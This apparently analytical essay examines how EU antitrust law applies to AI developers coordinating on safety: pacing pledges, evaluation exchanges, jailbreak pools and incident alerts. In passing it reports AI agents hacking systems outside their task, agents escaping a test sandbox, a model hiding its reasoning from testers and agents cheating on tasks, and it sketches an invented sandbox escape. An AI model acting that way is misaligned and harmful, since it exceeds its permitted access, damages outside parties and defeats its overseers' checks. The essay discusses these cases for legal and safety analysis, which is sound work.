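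AI developers could easily harm competition with good intentions. For example, they might agree not to advertise the results of safety tests because they worry that such advertising misleads customers. Customers would then find it harder to choose the safer model, and each developer would gain less from making its model safer. The developers could instead agree on how to measure the results and leave each company free to advertise them.

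### The proposals to pace frontier AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

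Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what others did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

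Competitors responded within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman later wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

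Critics questioned whether the companies should be in charge of a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow down. A competition authority would probably notice this too, since a slowdown can protect the companies that are ahead.

### The American lawsuit

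On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

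*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's acknowledgement that coordination would need a waiver. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not oppose requests for regulation either.

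The outcome will not bind the Commission, but a similar claim in Europe would face the same difficulty, because developers can agree in public that AI should develop more slowly without agreeing to slow their own work. The claimant could add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already holding private talks, which would help to prove contact between them. The claimant would still need evidence that the companies had reached a common understanding about their own pace, or had changed their conduct because of the talks.

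### Four ways to slow down

A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not infringe Article 101, which covers only coordination. It can announce the delay and explain why it thinks the model is dangerous. A rival that reads the announcement and independently decides to wait is also within the law. The position changes if the first developer calls its rivals beforehand to ask whether they will take advantage of the delay.

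Public pledges are riskier if they depend on what competitors do. Suppose developer A announces that it will hold back its next model for three months if B and C do the same, and both reply that they will. This is arguably an agreement, even though they have signed nothing. Making the pledges in public does not protect the developers. The Portuguese clubs also announced their agreement in a press release.

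The statements of September 2026 are less specific than this. Amodei's commitment on evaluators was unconditional, and Altman's promise to match it concerned outside inspection, not the speed of development. Altman's remark about slower progress is closer to a pledge on speed, but it includes no date or limit that a competitor could rely on.

An agreed ceiling on capabilities would carry the greatest legal risk. Suppose A, B and C agree that until 2029 none of them will train a model that can do more than half of its developer's research without human help. This directly limits technical development, even for a company that could go further safely. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, the developers would hold back one that may endanger it. But customers pay for more capable models, and the ceiling would remove the risk that a rival offers one first,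 so the agreement would probably still restrict competition by object.

An agreement that AI models must never help customers build biological weapons would not require developers to give up any legitimate competition. That would be harder to say of a broader ban on all advanced biology models, because those models could also help to develop medicines.

An agreement on minimum testing before release is the least likely to be found a restriction by object. It resembles the carmakers' specifications for parts, provided that each developer is free to test more thoroughly and to release its model as soon as it passes. Some models will reach customers later, but only because the tests take time.

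The legal risk depends heavily on the agreement's terms. Suppose developer A can complete the required tests in three weeks and developer D needs eight. If each may release its model once it passes, both have a reason to test more efficiently. If they agree that every model must wait twelve weeks regardless of the results, that incentive disappears and the agreement begins to look like a coordinated delay. The *Superleague* judgment suggests that a body controlled by the leading developers could also restrict competition by object if it could block other companies' models without clear criteria.

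### Can a safety aim change the object?

Developers defending a ceiling would probably argue that safety is part of the context and not just a good motive. Customers cannot easily see how safe a model is, so a developer that spends longer on safety may lose sales to one that does not. A serious accident could also lead governments to shut down much of the market. On this view, a temporary ceiling preserves the conditions for competition, as keeping football teams stable would have done if the season had resumed. The developers could also argue that nobody has enough experience of such agreements to presume them harmful.

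The opposing argument starts with the *Superleague* judgment, under which a legitimate objective is not decisive. The Portuguese clubs restricted one kind of competition so that they could compete on the pitch, whereas developers that adopted a ceiling would restrict competition in their main business. The carmakers were also held liable despite the lack of experience with agreements like theirs. If customers cannot judge safety, developers could publish comparable test results without limiting what anyone builds.

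Both sides could cite Amodei's essay. He describes a danger that competition makes worse, which supports the argument about context. But he also writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A competition lawyer could quote this as evidence that the companies want to remove a normal risk of competition. He also says that Anthropic has long tried to make companies compete on safety. The EU's antitrust chief has a similar view and sees competition as a way to reduce the risks of AI, Law360 reported.

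The United States is having a similar debate. In November 2026, antitrust experts answered a question about agreements to slow development for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that safety benefits should not be weighed against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 judgment against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding as necessary for public safety. Another noted that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anti-competitive standards.

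The opposing argument seems stronger for a general ceiling on capabilities. The defence would be more plausible for a short pause after a specific accident, if developers resumed work as soon as they had fixed the fault. Even then, the result would be hard to predict. A separate line of cases allows some restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public-interest objective, but Ashurst notes that it does not apply to restrictions by object.

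An agreed ceiling on development that restricts competition by object could still qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3), although Hogan Lovells calls this defence "hypothetical". The developers would have to show why minimum testing requirements would not be enough. Each leading company that joined would also reduce the competition left in the market, yet a pact that left one out may do little for safety.

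Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, and developers may lobby for it together. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI laws. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But an American law that merely allowed companies to agree on a speed limit would not protect them in the EU. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters relied on a law that exempted export cartels from American antitrust rules. The Court of Justice rejected their argument because the law did not require them to form a cartel.

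## Evaluation results and capability forecasts as commercially sensitive information

Developers can infringe Article 101 without agreeing to slow down development. If one tells another how well its next model performs or when it will be ready, the exchange may be unlawful in itself. Cooperation on safety involves a lot of such information, because test results, safety budgets and forecasts also reveal something about a company's products and plans.

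The law is concerned with "commercially sensitive" information, meaning information whose disclosure to a competitor can influence that competitor's market conduct. In its Guidelines, the European Commission describes it as information that a company in a competitive market would have to protect to maintain or improve its position. It can take any form, including a database, a slide or a remark in conversation.

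The Commission generally does not treat non-confidential technical matters that concern the whole industry, such as health and safety, or non-strategic scientific data that benefits consumers, as commercially sensitive. Much published safety research fits this description, but a developer's unpublished test results for its next model do not, because they are confidential and may reveal its strategy.

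### Collusion and exclusion

Exchanging information can make collusion easier. Suppose developer A plans to launch a model in March because it expects B to launch in April. If B tells A that its model will not be ready before July, A can wait until June without losing customers to B. Customers wait three more months for a better model, even though A and B have not agreed on anything. Companies can also use exchanges to reach an unspoken understanding, check whether the others are sticking to it, or spot and target newcomers.

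An exchange can also exclude companies that do not take part if the information is important for competing and the participants hold a large share of the market. In the Commission's 2022 *Insurance Ireland* decision, the participants held 98%. If the leading AI developers pooled their records of successful attacks on models and kept smaller developers out, those developers might struggle to sell a secure product. Access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, which may include a fee, reduces this risk but does not prevent collusion, because the participants still learn about each other.

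### What makes information sensitive

Information about future prices and quantities is the most sensitive, because it shows directly what a company will do. Costs, capacity, customers and plans to enter or leave a market can be sensitive too.

Aggregated figures are safer than figures for individual companies, but only if enough companies contribute. Suppose two developers exchange only the average share of computing power they use for safety, and the average is 12%. A developer that uses 8% then knows that the other uses 16%. Even with more participants, the Commission warns that aggregated prices could support collusion in a very tight and stable market, because they may reveal that someone has undercut the rest. Raw data may be less sensitive than processed data, particularly if each company analyses it with its own methods.

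Information usually becomes less sensitive with age. In past cases the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical. But Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* points out that no fixed age or frequency makes an exchange safe. Whether data is historical depends on the age of the data that companies in the industry use to make decisions. A chatbot's test results may be out of date within months, whereas a two-year-old plan for a data centre that opens next year is still current.

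Information that competitors and customers can easily find is usually not commercially sensitive. However, rivals may restrict competition if they privately exchange a more detailed version, exchange it more often than they publish it, or add comments about what everyone should do next.

Information exchanges are riskier when they are frequent and when the market is concentrated, transparent, stable and hard to enter. Frontier AI has few leading developers and very high entry costs, but it changes quickly and the models differ in many ways. Rapid change and varied models make long-term collusion difficult. They offer less protection against collusion over a single launch, because rivals would only need to know what happens in the next few months.

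### Exchanges that restrict competition by object

On 13 June 2001, representatives of the five Dutch mobile network operators met and discussed cutting the commission they paid dealers for selling subscriptions. The cut was due to take effect around 1 September. A sixth network was not expected, because the government had issued no further licences. The Dutch competition authority fined all five operators.

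Under the European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), an exchange of information has an anti-competitive object if it is capable of removing uncertainty about the "timing, extent and details" of changes a company will make to its conduct. The information does not have to concern consumer prices. One meeting may be enough, particularly if the companies want to coordinate a single change to one aspect of competition. The Court left the Dutch court to decide whether the operators' discussion met this test. AI developers could coordinate a one-off decision, such as a model's release date, at a single meeting.

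The Court went further in *Banco BPN*, a case about 14 Portuguese banks. According to the European Court of Justice's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), Portugal's competition authority had fined the banks €225 million for exchanging information every month between 2002 and 2013. They shared their current and planned "credit spreads" (the margins they add to their own borrowing costs) and how much each had lent in the previous month. The authority did not allege that they had also fixed prices.

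The Court held that an exchange of information can by itself restrict competition by object if the information is confidential and strategic. Information is confidential if companies on the market do not already know it. It is strategic if, combined with what the other companies know, it may reveal how a competitor intends to compete. The Court again left the final decision to the national court.

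Past data can therefore also be strategic. Murray (2024), in *Standalone Information Exchange*, explains that the banks' past lending figures were unlikely to reveal their intentions on their own, but might when combined with other information. For example, suppose a developer has always released its models six weeks after finishing its biological safety tests. If it tells a rival that the tests ended on 1 March, the rival can expect a launch in mid-April.

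The Court rejected several defences that AI developers might also try. The right-hand column below is hypothetical.

| The banks' defence | The Court's answer | A similar argument in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The exchanges were rare | One contact may be enough | We discuss our plans only at an annual safety meeting |
| They covered only part of the price | One aspect of competition is enough | We discuss only safety features |
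| They allowed benchmarking | This may justify comparing methods, but not revealing future intentions | We want to compare our next models' scores |
| Rivals had too little time to react before the changes took effect | Receiving the information early is enough to reduce uncertainty | We will publish the results next week anyway |
| No bank changed its prices as a result | Nobody has to prove an actual effect | We did not move our launch date |

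Mason Hayes & Curran's *Lenders beware* likewise warns that information can still be confidential shortly before a company publishes it.

The Commission's Guidelines list types of information that companies exchanged in earlier cases about restrictions by object:

- current prices and future pricing intentions;
- current and future production capacity;
- current or future commercial strategy;
- forecasts of current and future demand;
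- forecasts of future sales;
- future product characteristics that are relevant for consumers.

The last of these comes from the *Car Emissions* decision and is probably the most important for AI safety. Customers care about what a model will be able to do and how reliably it will behave.

An exchange on this list is not automatically a restriction by object. As with other agreements, if proven benefits for competition cast doubt on whether the exchange is harmful, an authority would have to examine its effects. But developers who reveal future intentions may struggle to prove such benefits. According to Macfarlanes' *The 225m question*, the Court held that exchanging future intentions about an aspect of competition "cannot pursue any objective aim other than that of distorting competition".

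That statement applies more clearly to bank margins than to safety warnings. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can help design a dangerous pathogen and warns its rivals to check their own models. The warning has an obvious purpose other than distorting competition, and the developer could argue that it describes a hazard, not a commercial intention. An authority might reply that the warning also reveals how good the next model is at biology. The developer would have a much stronger argument if the warning described only the dangerous ability and how to test for it, without mentioning the model's other scores or its release date.

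### The presumption that companies use what they learn

In a concerted-practice case, an authority rarely has to prove that the contact influenced the companies' later conduct. The law presumes that a company takes account of what it has learned from a competitor while it remains active on the market. This presumption applies even after a single meeting, and the company bears the burden of rebutting it.

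Two developers may both be liable even when information flows in only one direction, for example if developer A describes its launch plans to developer B, and B listens without objecting. B might try to show that it had already set its launch date and kept to it for unrelated reasons, but dated internal documents would be much better evidence of this than its staff's memories.

It is safer for B to distance itself from the exchange. According to the Guidelines, B should immediately say that it cannot discuss the subject and ask to change it. If the others carry on, B's representatives should leave, make the reason clear to everyone, and make sure the minutes record it. Whether B has distanced itself depends on whether the other participants understood that it objected. B can also report the exchange to the authorities.

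The same rule applies to messages. If a researcher at B receives unreleased test scores from a friend at A, the researcher should reply that B does not want such information. A message to an employee's personal email address does not by itself prove that the employee knew its contents. The company must be allowed to show, for instance, that the employee never received it.

Distancing is awkward when the information concerns a danger. If B hears that A's next model learned to hide its reasoning from testers, B would be irresponsible not to check its own models for the same behaviour. Nothing in the case law suggests that such a check is a problem. The presumption concerns B's conduct on the market, so B would need to keep the warning away from the people who decide on prices and launches.

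### AI data from least to most sensitive

No authority has ranked the information that AI developers exchange. The table offers an order inferred from the Guidelines and the two judgments.

| Information | What a rival could learn | Closest category in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Nothing that customers cannot see too | Public information |
| Unpublished tests of a released model | Weaknesses of a product already on sale | Past or current data |
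| Dangerous-capability results for an unreleased model | That the model exists, how far along it is and roughly what it can do | Future product characteristics |
| Safety costs | How much a developer could save by testing less, and how far it could cut prices | Costs |
| Training compute plans | How large the next models could be, and when | Future capacity |
| Forecasts of a developer's own capabilities | What its next products will do | Future product characteristics and strategy |
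| Release dates | When it will compete with a new product | Timing of future conduct |

Dangerous-capability results are the hardest to place in the table. A statement that a model stays below an agreed danger threshold reveals little about the model's commercial value, but a full set of its biology and coding scores, with test dates, would belong near the bottom.

Information about safety costs can be commercially sensitive because these costs can account for a large part of the cost of running a model. In one of the Commission's examples, three companies with 80% of a stable market frequently exchange their individual costs, supposedly for benchmarking. The Commission thinks that this may restrict competition by object and that a third party could instead collect the data and produce an anonymous ranking. Even a ranking might reveal too much if it covered only three large AI developers.

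Plans for training compute resemble plans for future production capacity. Developers often announce new data centres, so their total capacity may be partly public, but they usually do not disclose how they intend to divide it between training the next model, serving customers and safety research.

Forecasts vary most in how much sensitive information they reveal. A prediction that AI will automate most research by 2028 is an opinion about the industry, and rivals can debate it like any scientific question. If a developer uses unpublished experiments to predict that its own next model will do so, it has disclosed a product plan. A joint forecasting exercise could easily lead to such disclosures if participants explain the reasons for their estimates. Using only public evidence would be safer.

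Release dates come last because rivals need to infer little from them. A rival that learns a release date knows when it will face new competition and how long it can safely wait.

### The cross-evaluation of 2025

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their findings. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models generally followed a developer's instructions well when users tried to override them. They were less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models, and in tests for false statements they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

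The exchange probably involved little commercially sensitive information. The models were already on sale, and OpenAI used Claude through the public interface. But both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced every result. Publishing the results also helped customers by showing that one company's models refused more often and the other's made more mistakes.

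The conversations around the tests carried more risk than the results. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the testing but before publishing its report on 27 August. It later described GPT-5 as much less prone to flattering users and inventing facts. If it had told Anthropic about these improvements before the launch, it would have disclosed future product characteristics. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did.

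A second round on unreleased models would be more useful for safety, because the companies could fix faults before release. It would also show each company what the other was about to sell. The companies would therefore need safeguards such as a clean team, a restricted group that keeps the data away from commercial staff.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that AI developers normally keep secret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on text from its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. According to the paper, the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. The data also include an unreleased internal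 model.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform common safety standards. He acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing the figures "at a real cost to itself".

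Most of the figures describe models that customers can already use, so they are past data. Information about the internal model and Pachocki's forecasts are more sensitive. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should follow at about 0.68 to 0.7. Rivals can learn something from this about what OpenAI expects to build, but not which product it will sell or when.

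The Commission says that companies in a competitive market normally have no incentive to publish commercially sensitive information, so an authority might ask why OpenAI did. OpenAI has a good answer, because researchers and governments can use the figures to follow AI progress. METR, the evaluation organisation that published the analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, used them for this within two days of their publication. News that progress has accelerated is also more likely to make rivals speed up than slow down.

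Pachocki hopes that the figures will provide a basis for "future pacing efforts". If developers later agreed among themselves to limit their progress, the legal assessment could change, because regular loss figures would let each check whether the others were complying. The Commission regards such monitoring as one of the main ways exchanges stabilise a cartel, and it would assess the exchange as part of the agreement. If a law set the limit, a regulator could use the same figures to enforce it, and developers would not need to send them to each other.

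Developers should be especially careful about privately sharing information that adds to the public record. If OpenAI and a competitor exchanged monthly loss figures for models still in training, OpenAI's past publication of similar data would not be a defence.

### A public tracker of cheating

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan opened a public tracker that shows how often AI agents from different developers cheat on tasks. This raises the least concern of the three cases because Gray Swan runs the tests itself and customers see the results at the same time as the developers do. Customers can then choose a more honest agent, which gives developers a reason to compete on honesty.

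Even frequent updates should not be a problem. The Commission accepts that petrol stations display their current prices, although nearby competitors can read them, because drivers benefit from comparing them.

The risk would increase if developers gave the tracker's operator confidential information about future models and the operator passed it on. A developer can be liable for this indirect exchange if it agreed to the exchange, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the exchange and accepted the risk. The operator can also be liable if it knowingly contributed to the developers' anti-competitive aims. A testing company that works for several developers therefore needs to keep each developer's unreleased results separate.

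### Public statements as signals

Companies can also coordinate through statements in the press. In one of the Commission's examples, four suppliers with 70% of a market announce prices months in advance and often revise them before they take effect. Their executives also comment on how competitors should change their prices. Competitors can use the announcements to negotiate in public, while customers cannot rely on them because they keep changing. The Commission would probably treat this as a restriction by object.

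In another example, a chief executive tells investors that the industry needs higher prices, promises to follow any increase by competitors and says the industry is "disciplined enough" to manage it. This is an invitation to collude, and it can become a concerted practice if competitors make similar statements or take it into account in their own decisions.

An AI developer could issue the same kind of invitation by publicly offering to delay its next model if competitors delay theirs. Competitors would learn exactly what they have to do, but customers would not have a date to plan around, as they would if the developer announced a firm release date.

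Published safety policies can raise a similar problem. A developer might state that it will relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. The public has an interest in knowing this, and the developer may only want to be honest about commercial pressure. But rivals also learn how the developer would react to their conduct. The Commission lists this as a type of signal that can restrict competition by object unless it clearly benefits customers. A policy that refers to the level of danger in the world, without specifying what competitors would have to do to trigger a change, would be easier to defend.

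Amodei's September essay is closer to the Commission's second example than most statements about AI safety are, because it urged competitors to agree on limits. But it also contributed to a political debate, and the Commission generally does not regard information about public policy as commercially sensitive. An authority would have more reason to investigate if chief executives began to respond to each other with details of their plans.

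A competitor that hears such details in public can protect itself by publicly rejecting the idea or reporting the statement to the authorities. If it replies that it welcomes the proposal and then delays its own model, it will have to explain why the delay is unconnected to its reply.

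## Lawful exchanges of incident and threat data

Developers can usually warn each other about an attack without revealing how they plan to compete, because the warning is mostly about the attacker or a software flaw. The European Commission's Guidelines give a similar example, in which a brand owner finds someone selling fakes on a social media platform and asks for the seller's name, IP address and email address to be shared with other platforms. The Commission says this exchange does not restrict competition by object and probably involves no commercially sensitive information. It still wants the platforms to document what they exchange, and suggests non-disclosure agreements.

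An AI developer that catches hackers using its model could probably pass their account details and methods to other developers on the same basis. Data protection law would apply separately. Each developer should decide for itself whom to block. If they all agreed to refuse the same customers, a customer wrongly accused by one developer would lose access to every leading model.

Exchanges about distillation are a harder case. A company that trains its model on a rival's outputs may be breaking the rival's terms of service, but it may also be a competitor that the exchange could help exclude from the market. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's director told American legislators that companies need clear guidance on what security information antitrust law lets them share, especially about distillation.

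Reports of a developer's own accidents are more sensitive than reports of outside attacks, because they also describe its models and tests.

### Safeguards

The Commission advises companies to exchange only what their purpose requires. Developers can apply this by writing down what the recipient will do with each item. A rival needs a faulty program's version number to find and replace the program, but not the name of the customer who reported the fault.

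Aggregation works for statistics but not for urgent warnings, because developers need the details of a flaw to repair it. If only a few developers contribute, even a total can reveal too much about each of them. A range would hide more, for example 10 to 50 escape attempts by AI agents instead of exactly 40.

Delaying the release of data involves a similar trade-off. An alert about a current attack is useless if it arrives a month late, but a study of last year's incidents loses little by omitting the latest quarter. Developers can therefore send alerts immediately and withhold details of an unreleased model until it is on sale.

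If a company has to receive sensitive information, it can use a clean team, whose members take no part in commercial operations and follow strict confidentiality rules. Security engineers could qualify, but a research director who helps choose launch dates could not. A start-up with 20 employees may have nobody who understands the models but has no say in the products.

Such a company could use a trustee, an independent third party that collects, checks and combines the data. Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024) compares a trustee to a black box, because companies cannot see each other's data. The law firm also recommends a written framework for the cooperation and a list of employees with access to the information.

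Before a meeting, companies should check the agenda for sensitive subjects, and they may bring a competition lawyer. Circulating the minutes soon afterwards helps participants notice an accidental disclosure and object to it. If there is no time to write an agenda for an emergency call, a standard incident form can replace it.

The Commission combines these safeguards in an example about shortages of essential medical products. A trade association wants to collect data on manufacturers' stocks and production capacity, which would normally be very sensitive. The Commission accepts that the project does not in principle restrict competition by object, but its effects still need assessment. A consultant could receive the individual data and return only aggregated results. Manufacturers could exchange more only if indispensable, and they would have to stop once the shortage was no longer urgent.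 AI developers facing a large attack on several models could set up a temporary exchange on similar terms.

### Data pools and access for outsiders

In a data pool, companies contribute to a common database and can use some or all of what the others contribute. The Commission's general rule is that each participant should see only its own data and the final, aggregated information from the others. A trustee can manage the pool and should collect only the data needed for the pool's purpose.

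This rule does not fit a collection of jailbreaks very well, because a developer needs the actual prompts to improve its defences. But the rule exists to protect commercially sensitive information, and an attacker's prompt reveals little about a developer's plans. The pool could therefore treat some parts of each record differently from others. The arrangement below is inferred from the Guidelines.

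| Part of the record | What other developers see | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's prompt | Full text, without personal data or the model's name | Full text |
| Models on which it worked, and how often | Combined figures | Individual figures |
| Model's harmful answer | Nothing | Only what is needed to confirm that the attack worked |
| Developer's own defences | Nothing | Nothing |

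Like other exchanges, a pool of important information that covers much of the market can disadvantage outsiders, even if it only delays their access. Members of such a pool should admit competitors by objective and transparent criteria. They can require newcomers to contribute data, though a small developer may have few attacks to report. A security check also seems reasonable for access to a collection of working jailbreaks, if the founding members must pass it too.

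### *Asnef-Equifax*

The leading judgment on such systems concerns a register of Spanish borrowers, which lenders used to check whether an applicant had repaid earlier loans. Këllezi (2006), in *Admissibilité d'un système d'échange d'informations entre établissements financiers*, explains that the lenders' national association created and managed the register, and that Spain's competition tribunal exempted it in 1999. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged it, and the Spanish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

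In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that the credit register did not by its nature restrict competition, so its legality depended on its effects. The Court thought the register would probably help lenders predict defaults, make it easier for borrowers to change lender, and allow new lenders to compete without years of customer records. The commentary *Information Exchanges and the Consumer Interest* (2007) likewise notes that lenders could make better-informed offers.

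The Court concluded that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if:

1. the market is not highly concentrated;
2. the system does not allow lenders to be identified;
3. the conditions of access and use do not discriminate between lenders, in law or in practice.

Some borrowers would pay more or be refused credit because of the register. The Court said that this need not prevent an exemption, because the relevant test is the overall effect on consumers in the market. By analogy, a shared list of suspected attackers could be lawful even if it sometimes caused trouble for honest security researchers.

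Frontier AI would probably fail the first condition, and with so few developers it may be easy to guess who reported an incident. That would not make an exchange unlawful, but an authority would examine its effects more closely. A register of attackers is also easier to defend than a register of accidents, because it describes outsiders, as the Spanish register did, rather than the competitors themselves.

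### Intermediaries that connect competitors

A trustee that is supposed to stop competitors from sharing sensitive information can itself become the channel for sharing it. In a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, competitors exchange information through a common supplier, customer, platform or trade association without meeting. A testing company that passes one developer's launch date to another would be such a hub, and it can be liable along with the developers.

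The Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *VM Remonts* concerned a Latvian tender to supply food to schools. A service provider helping one company with its bid used that company's figures to prepare two rival bids. The Court held that a company is not liable for its service provider passing on information if the company did not know of this and could not reasonably have foreseen it. A developer therefore has good reason to include a ban on disclosure in its contract with a trustee, and to check that the trustee complies.

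An intermediary can be liable even if it does not sell the product in question. The Court confirmed this in 2015 in a case about AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels of plastics-additive makers.

Software can also be the hub. The Commission warns that competitors may collude if they feed sensitive data into a shared pricing tool. Several developers would run a similar risk if they used the same AI system to decide when their models were ready for release, and it based its advice on all their confidential test results. Their launch dates could become coordinated even if no employee saw a rival's data.

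### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main existing exchange takes place under an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed by March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data). Threats include groups that try to gain unauthorised access to models. "Capabilities of concern" include the ability to help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

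The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the Forum's members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that can serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May 2026, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies but gave no examples or figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exchange has achieved.

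In line with the Guidelines, the agreement lets recipients use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as detecting threats and repairing their own systems. But one purpose is the safe development of models, and members may create training data to correct known safety problems, which could also improve their products.

Capabilities of concern are the most sensitive category, because a member that reports what an unreleased model can do may be disclosing characteristics of a future product. The Frontier Model Forum mentions legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law, but it does not explain whether reports are anonymous or which employees receive them. The Forum's staff would also need to be independent of its members to act as trustees, because they would have to protect those members' data.

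Access could become a problem too. The Frontier Model Forum's six members do not include SpaceX or Mistral, for instance. In February the Forum planned to test the exchange with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would reduce the risk of exclusion if the Forum chose the non-members by objective criteria.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris supporting shared alerts about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. Google and Meta did not sign, although both belong to the Forum.

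The signatories committed in general terms to information sharing and early warning. They only recognised the value of AI companies sharing timely information with each other about serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and other warning signs. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

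The declaration could help developers show that an alert has a legitimate purpose, but it does not require them to exchange anything, so Article 101 still applies in full. If the signatories build a channel that becomes important for competing, they may have to admit Google, Meta and smaller developers.

### Reports to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm is unsure whether this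 will hold in practice.

A report to the AI Office is not an exchange between competitors, and the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets. A developer can therefore include details that it should keep from rivals, such as the name and full abilities of an unreleased model. The reporting duty does not require the developer to send rivals a copy, so the Act does not protect the developer under competition law if it does so.

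It is unclear which accidents developers must report. By October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary exchanges suit near misses better than formal reports do. Companies might share less if every warning to a rival triggered a duty to report. This is plausible, but relying on voluntary exchanges would also let developers decide which near misses the authorities hear about.

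### A worked example: an agent escapes

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier.

In a simpler, invented case, developer A tests the hacking skills of an unreleased agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The sandbox has a faulty download tool that can reach the whole internet. The agent escapes through this tool and uses a leaked password to enter a university's server. Developer A notices after three hours and stops the agent. Developer B uses the same sandbox software.

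A should immediately report the fault to the university and to the company that makes the sandbox, which can repair it for everyone. A trustee then sends the same short alert to B and every other developer known to use the software.

| Field | Entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and time | Alert 17, 3 March, 16:00 | B, at once |
| Status | Agent stopped; no copy of the model escaped | B, at once |
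| Faulty software | Download tool in sandbox version 4.2 | B, at once |
| Way out | The tool accepts requests to any internet address | B, at once |
| Actions outside | Entered a server with a leaked password | B, at once |
| Signs to look for | Downloads from unapproved addresses | B, at once |
| Temporary repair | Turn off the download tool | B, at once |
| Source | Developer A | Trustee |
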